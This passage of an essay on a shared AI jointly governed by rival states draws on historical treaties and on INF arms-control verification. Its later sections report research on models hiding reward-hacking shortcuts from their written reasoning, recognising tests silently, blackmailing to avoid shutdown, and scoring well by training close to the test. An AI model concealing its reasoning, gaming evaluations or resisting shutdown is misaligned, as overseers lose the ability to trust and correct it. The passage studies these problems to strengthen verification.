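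This is a problem for any shared AI that maximises a weighted sum, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite loss. Suppose B gives the destruction of a holy site a score of −100, and the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The AI would then destroy the site for any project that A scores above about 67. Scoring the destruction at minus infinity would be no better, since the AI would then have to avoid every action with the slightest chance of destroying the site. A prohibition on deliberately damaging the site fits B's view better, and B doesn't have to say how large a gain would justify destroying it.

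Prohibitions can be abused in a different way. A government could call anything it wanted sacred, and other governments would struggle to disprove it. To discourage this, each government could accept a limit of, say, ten absolute prohibitions, so that using one on a tariff would leave one fewer for its holy sites.

### An AI that changes its principals' wishes

An AI that teaches children, advises ministers and answers people's questions might change what people want. The principals would then judge the agreement about the AI's goals by wishes that the agreement had helped to form. A concession of land can change who would win the next war, as Fearon showed in 1996, but it does not change what the land's owner wants.

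Suppose 60% of B's citizens object to a shared AI's goals when it starts work. Each year, the AI's advice wins over 1% of those who still object. After 19 years, most citizens approve, even though the AI treats them no better than before. If B's government held a vote then, it might treat the result as proof that the original agreement was fair.

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points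 more than the debaters. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were also very poor at detecting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

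Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

A shared AI would talk to the same people many times, so repeated exposure is a better test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers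 conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign that the large effects reported in such studies occur outside them. These findings make a sudden mass conversion by a shared AI seem unlikely. They are less reassuring about slow change, because eight weeks is much shorter than a childhood, and adults' opinions on one economic policy may be more settled than a child's sense of right and wrong. Governments would also struggle to notice a shift of one point a year while people were changing their minds for many other reasons.

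People are entitled to approve of something they used to oppose. Education changes people's values too, and a citizen who learns that an AI has cut deaths in hospitals has a good reason to think better of it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, approval should count for more when it follows open argument than when it follows deception. But people who face 37 claims in one conversation and rarely notice which are false may not be able to inspect the reasons they receive.

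Requiring the AI to be accurate would help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. Models that were allowed to lie could strengthen people's belief in a theory as well as weaken it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The principals of a shared AI could adopt such a rule without agreeing on anything else the AI should value. But the AI could still choose which facts to mention, and that choice could favour one principal.

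The principals could also measure the AI's influence. They could record what each population wanted from the AI before it began advising people. They could then let some schools and towns, chosen at random, use other systems or none, and compare opinions there with opinions elsewhere. If approval rose only among people who used the shared AI, the cause might be its advice or its good work. Neither government should treat the higher approval as consent until it knows which.

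### Augsburg and Westphalia

European rulers had a similar fear of conversion in the sixteenth century, when winning over a neighbour's subjects could weaken its government. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 followed two wars between the Catholic emperor of the Holy Roman Empire and Lutheran princes. In the text published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised to leave each other's religion and property alone and not to induce each other's subjects to change faith. With some exceptions, each ruler could choose which of the two faiths their territory would follow.

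Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families. The emigration clause, which also appears in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, required them to pay any taxes they owed, and lords could still charge serfs for their freedom. The right was therefore worth most to people who could afford to leave.

The Peace of Augsburg called for further talks to reunite the church, but kept its terms in force if those talks failed. Catholics and Lutherans could both sign without admitting they were wrong, and each could expect to be proved right eventually. OscarD's proposal for a consensus superintelligence relies on a similar hope, but the rulers at Augsburg did not make control of their territories depend on that hope coming true.

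The treaty's weaknesses came from cases that its territorial borders did not settle. It covered only Catholics and Lutherans, which left out the growing number of Calvinists. The two sides also could not agree on what should happen if a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory became a Protestant. King Ferdinand, acting for the emperor, decreed that such a bishop would lose his office. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep both his lands and one of the seven votes that chose the emperor. Protestants already held three of those votes, so his would have given them a majority and let them choose the next emperor. Catholic troops drove him out in a war that lasted several years.

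Even so, the settlement governed relations between Catholic and Protestant rulers until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, according to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, an encyclopedia article. That war killed millions. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended it in 1648, kept the idea of separate territories but relied much less on the ruler's beliefs.

The most useful device in the Peace of Westphalia was a fixed reference date. The text in German History in Documents and Images shows that whichever faith held a church property on 1 January 1624 was to keep it. Protestants had wanted to return to 1618, before the Catholic victories, while an earlier peace had used a date in 1627 that suited Catholics better. Once both sides had settled on 1624, nobody could gain by seizing a church. Many disputes became questions about who had held a property on that day rather than about which faith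 was true.

The treaty also protected Catholics and Lutherans who lived under a ruler of the other faith. Those who had worshipped publicly in 1624 could continue. Rulers had to let the rest worship at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. A ruler's conversion no longer had to change his subjects' religion. When the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

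A ruler could still order some dissenters to leave. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants, many at very short notice. They suffered badly, but Prussia took in most of them.

The treaty barred the empire as a whole from deciding religious questions by majority vote. When Catholics and Protestants divided into two parties, they had to settle the matter by "amicable agreement alone". Some places could not be divided between the faiths, so the faiths shared them. In four mixed cities, including Augsburg, the treaty gave each faith half of the public offices. The bishopric of Osnabrück alternated between a Catholic bishop and a Lutheran prince until 1802. These shared offices resemble a shared AI more closely than the separate principalities do. But taking turns would be risky with an AI, because one government could use its turn to do something its successor couldn't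 undo.

The Peace of Westphalia recognized Calvinists alongside Catholics and Lutherans but excluded every other faith. It also required magistrates to ban attacks on the settlement in preaching, teaching or writing. Exhaustion after thirty years of war and guarantees from France and Sweden helped the peace last, so its success doesn't prove that similar terms would satisfy governments that had not yet fought. Still, the treaty governed the empire's politics for more than 150 years while Catholics and Protestants continued to disagree about religion.

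### Trading one value for another

Supporters of early agreements can reply that different values create opportunities as well as conflict. In a moral trade between people with different values, each side gives up something it cares little about so that the other can do better by its own standards. Forethought gives the possibility of such trades as one reason to prefer a future with at least two value systems.

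The even split described earlier left A and B each only 0.05 better off than with nothing. But people seldom object equally to everything their neighbours do. Suppose two thirds of each side's loss comes from how the other uses just a tenth of its share, such as factory farming for one and demolishing shrines for the other. If both sides stop, then even if they leave that tenth idle, each gets 0.45 from its own share and loses 0.15 because of the other's. Each is then 0.3 better off than with nothing, six times as much as before, although neither has changed its values.

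Such trades also fit what Ginges and colleagues found. Absolutists resented being offered money to compromise a sacred value, but softened when the other side gave up something it held sacred. A practical concession that fails when money is offered for it might therefore succeed when the other side gives up something sacred instead.

Forethought also describes trades that depend on the answer to a moral question. In one example, Ava thinks resources would matter much more if there were objective facts about right and wrong, while Ben's moral motivation doesn't depend on the question. Suppose each has 10 units of resources and thinks there is a 50% chance that such facts exist. Ava values a unit at 1 if they exist and at 0.2 if they don't, while Ben values it at 0.6 either way. Without a trade, each expects a value of 6. If they agree that Ben will give Ava 5 units if the facts exist and Ava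 will give Ben 6 if they don't, Ava expects 7.9 and Ben 6.3.

Someone has to decide which side won, and Forethought suggests using an AI that both sides trust. In a deal between governments, the shared AI itself should not be the judge. By then it might have spent years advising the philosophers whose work it would assess, and either government could suspect it of steering them. A separate system, or a mixed panel of people and AIs, would be easier to defend.

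Moral trade also gives people a reason to behave badly. If A can get a concession by giving up something B hates, A might plan more things that B hates, including some it wouldn't otherwise want. This is a moral form of threat advantage. A reference date would help here too. The principals could agree that nobody gets credit for giving up a practice that began after the talks were announced. An AI would make it easy to start new practices quickly, so they should choose the date before anyone knows it will matter.

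Forethought adds that trades based on impartial moral aims can benefit people who share those aims but took no part in the deal, so many people could achieve more by each contributing a little to a joint trade. It also warns that any one contributor could hold out for better terms, and that large groups are harder to organise. Governments might do better to start with a few two-party exchanges, on matters where each side can see whether the other has stopped.

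### Separate spheres inside one AI

Governments that cannot agree on goals can still agree on limits and on separate areas of authority. Of the lessons from the Augsburg and Westphalia settlements, this one applies best to an AI. Dividing authority by territory is harder, because one AI may work in two countries at once.

The simplest substitute is for the AI to follow each principal's rules when handling that principal's affairs, such as running its schools. Goldstein and Salib's joint lab goes further by giving each country its own version of the model, which makes the separation clearer but leaves two powerful AIs on opposite sides. The principals could also split the AI's working time equally, with each using its share as it chooses within the agreed prohibitions.

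Individuals would need something like the right to emigrate. If A and B let citizens choose which set of rules the AI follows in their personal affairs, dissenters could switch without leaving home. The choice would mean little if people lost their medical records, their savings or access to the best model when they switched. Governments would also have to decide who chooses for children. Westphalia's provision for sending children to schools elsewhere is one model, but many governments would resist it.

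Some matters cannot be confined to one side's sphere. If A's part of the AI releases an engineered organism, the organism may spread to B. A government that believes digital minds can suffer will object even if they suffer only on the other side's servers. The AI could be allowed to act on such matters only when both principals agree, just as Catholics and Protestants had to agree on religious matters. That rule favours whoever prefers the status quo, so the principals should keep the list of shared matters short and decide in advance what the AI may do in an emergency.

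The parties to an agreement should use a reference date sparingly. A record of what people wanted before the AI arrived is valuable for measuring its influence, but making that record a permanent objective would lock in those preferences. The Peace of Westphalia could safely fix the ownership of churches as of a reference date because people were still free to change their minds in private.

The principals should also depart from both treaties on persuasion. They could forbid the AI to promote either side's values, or the agreement itself, to people who haven't asked for its opinion. But if someone asks what is wrong with the agreement, the AI should give the strongest criticisms it knows. The rulers of 1648 feared that argument would restart a war, and perhaps they were right. When an AI advises almost everyone, however, a population that had never heard a good case against the agreement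 would be a greater danger to it than argument would.

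## Checking compliance: counting weapons and inspecting goals

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, has worked best between states for promises about objects that inspectors can count. Anyone in the Holy Roman Empire could also see which faith held a church. If two governments forbade a shared AI to promote either side's values, they would find it much harder to tell whether the AI was complying.

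### Inspectors at the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

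Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them, so inspectors had a specific claim to check on every later visit. They checked the declared numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the old bases had closed. The United States sent 129 teams to watch eliminations in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and less often later. The inspectors named the site only after they landed, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

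Satellites covered places that inspectors could not visit, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. For the first few years, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile garages so that satellites could see inside.

The most unusual measure was a permanent watch on one factory in each country. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of each, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range. As *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains, the two missiles looked much alike from the outside, so the Americans wanted to check whatever left the plant. They could X-ray the missile containers and open a few each year.

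### Why enemies accepted the results

The ban was total, so a single banned missile found after the deadline would have proved a violation. Missiles also need crews, bases, factories and test flights, so a government that wanted a useful secret force would have had to hide all of them.

Larger violations are easier to find. Imagine a country with 100 declared sites, 20 of which inspectors visit at random each year. If it hides missiles at one site, the inspectors have a 20% chance of going there in any year. If it needs five sites, they have a 68% chance of visiting at least one in a year and a 97% chance over three years. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for several American presidents, considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond, even if it missed smaller ones.

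Both countries could tolerate small violations because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. The inspections also revealed little, since inspectors standing outside a gate could measure a missile without learning how to build one.

The treaty ran into trouble over a missile's range, which nobody could count. From 2013 the United States complained that a Russian missile, later identified as the 9M729, could fly farther than 500 kilometres. Russia repeatedly denied any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, but an inspection might not have settled the dispute, because nobody can tell a missile's exact range by looking at it. Russia displayed the missile's launch container in January 2019, but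 American officers stayed away. The United States left the treaty that August.

### Counting chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) modelled much of its draft treaty against building superintelligence on arms control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI chips suit this approach because they are expensive and specialised, a few factories make nearly all of them, and a frontier model needs thousands.

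The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² operations, and governments would ban any above 10²⁴. The ban would start at 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips, would have to move the hardware to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

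These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the maximum. A secret cluster of 1,000 would reach the maximum in a month, so inspectors would have to find it quickly. At the same price per chip, the cluster would cost about $31 million, which is little for a government. One hidden AI project could also matter far more than one hidden missile.

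Several of the draft's methods come from the INF Treaty and its successors. Inspectors would watch chip factories much as they watched Votkinsk. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run, and an international technical body could examine the model partway through and pause the training. Data centres in other countries would raise a problem the INF Treaty also faced. Many of the missiles it covered stood on allies' territory, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that those countries had to consent to inspections.

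Chips are harder to check than the two similar missiles at Votkinsk, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a banned model. MIRI's technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which large training runs depend on. It would shut down any site where it could not check what the chips were doing.

Operations are also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts some research. Because satellites cannot detect new ideas, it relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations.

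Scher and colleagues draw on studies of layered verification, which combines checks that should fail for different reasons. The layers include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, intelligence gathering, and staff who can report violations safely. If four independent checks each missed 30% of secret projects, together they would miss fewer than 1%. But if they all relied on the same incomplete list of chips, they could all miss the same project.

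Many of these tools do not exist yet. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty starts with research on verification methods, and Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, also relies on unbuilt tools. Even so, Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, which is a reason to start soon.

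### The same training, different values

Counting chips and training operations can show whether someone is training an AI that the agreement forbids. The principals of a shared AI also have to know what goals a permitted AI will pursue. Inspectors could account for every chip in its data centre and every operation in its training without learning whether it would favour one principal over another.

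Even watching part of the training closely may not be enough to verify a model's goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before their final training. Two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. A principal that joined only for the final stage would have seen the same training in both cases.

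The written specification is the easiest part to inspect. Every principal can read it, argue over it and check that nobody has altered it. But it describes what the developer intends, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match. Behaviour can also depend on details the text doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary by model and language. Two governments whose citizens speak different languages would want the same measurement for their shared AI, even if its specification looked even-handed.

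### What the training data leaves open

The principals could also inspect the training data, but a tiny part of it may have a large effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. Its 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved behaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

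In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a dataset of three million tokens would make up one part in five million. An inspector who read a million tokens at random would probably see none of it. The principals could read all of the smaller datasets used in the last stages of training, but Li and colleagues' results show that the earlier stages matter too. Data can also pass a safety screen and still teach a model something its developers did not want.

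Inspecting the training process would fill some of these gaps. The principals could record the code, the data and the order of the steps, then repeat parts of the training to check the records. This would make it hard for one side to swap in a different model. But small choices can change the result greatly, and the inspectors would have to recognise which ones matter. For example, to produce the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. When they left out that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% when they included it.

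### Passing the test

Testing an AI seems more direct, since the principals care most about what it does. The model in Kutasov and colleagues' main experiment at first misbehaved in 22% of test cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

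Training on situations so close to the test made the score a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Separate audits found no matching improvement in its general behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models did in unfamiliar situations. The developer of a shared AI could produce the same misleading result by accident, or on purpose if it knew which tests the other principals would run. Each principal should therefore keep some tests secret.

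Other training carried over much better. The advice conversations improved behaviour in very different audits. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped, and the benefit lasted through later training. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best. Principals could expect some of their AI's training to carry over to new situations, but could not be sure in advance which parts.

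An AI that passes every test may still fail in use. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its principals can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time in similar cases. If it makes 100,000 decisions a year, it could still fail about 100 times. The rate could be much higher in cases unlike the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that merely giving the AI in a scenario a name other than Claude made misbehaviour more common. They acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

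### Reasoning that goes unwritten

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors could read it for signs of disloyalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. In one Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

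Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

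This was a small run and not part of any released model. But an inspector who read only the reasoning would have seen the model mention shortcuts less and less, and might have concluded that it was improving. Principals could agree never to penalise what the AI writes in its reasoning, and could check the training code for such penalties. They would have to check carefully, because Google introduced its penalty by accident.

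Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody makes that mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

### Looking inside the model

Inspectors could instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that puts activations into words. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the information in the activation.

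In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The tool also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This method is one of the more promising for the principals of a shared AI, because an AI that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

The tool is still far from reliably reading an AI's goals. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The principals would also have to agree on who builds it, since a biased tool could hide what it was meant to find. Complete explanations of how a model works are probably a long way off. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious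 attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more practical problems.

### How much joint building would help

Principals who built an AI together would have far more access than any arms inspector has had. The Americans at Votkinsk stood outside the gate, whereas engineers from A and B could write the training code in the same room, approve every change jointly, save the model at each stage and test it whenever they liked. This would make it hard for one side to plant a secret bias, as it would be with a jointly built enforcer.

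Giving all the builders access to a shared AI is a strong reply to the worry that a partner might cheat, but a weaker one to the worry that nobody knows what the AI will do. Anthropic has full access to its own models and still cannot rule out serious misbehaviour. One of Google's own training runs penalised something it was not supposed to. Arms inspectors understood missiles well but lacked access to them, whereas the builders of a shared AI would have access to a system they did not fully understand.

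A bargain may suffer less when both sides lack the same information than when only one side has it, because neither can exploit the other's ignorance. But a principal with better researchers might discover that the AI favored its interests and keep that secret.

Access is also risky because engineers could take what they learn to a rival project at home. They might even be able to copy a model's parameters, whereas inspectors could not have taken an SS-20 missile home with them. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information as a drawback of their agreement, and a joint project would expose much more.

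### Promising what others can check

Arms negotiators often chose to limit what they could check. In 1972 the first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles applied to launchers, because the two countries could count silos and submarines in satellite images but couldn't tell how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement held, but both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. A limit that is easy to check can shift competition to things it doesn't cover. A limit on chips, for example, might shift competition to better training methods.

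Governments that share an AI should promise only what the others can check. Each can promise to keep its computing power below a ceiling, to train the AI only with the agreed code and data, and to change it only with everyone's approval. They can't credibly promise that the AI will be fair, so although the specification can state fairness as an aim, no government should depend on the AI's fairness for its security.

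The principals can partly measure whether the AI is impartial. They could give it 2,000 invented disputes between countries A and B, with the countries' roles reversed in half of them. An impartial AI should side with A about 1,000 times, and chance alone would seldom move the total by more than 45. If it sided with A 1,100 times, B would have good evidence of bias. Each government could write half of the disputes and keep them secret until the test. A good result would apply only to the kind of dispute tested, so it would not justify putting the AI in charge of weapons.

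The agreement should also specify which results count as a breach. The United States and Russia argued over the 9M729 missile for about six years without settling what would prove its range. If the principals of a shared AI argued about its loyalty for that long, it would keep making decisions for both of them in the meantime.
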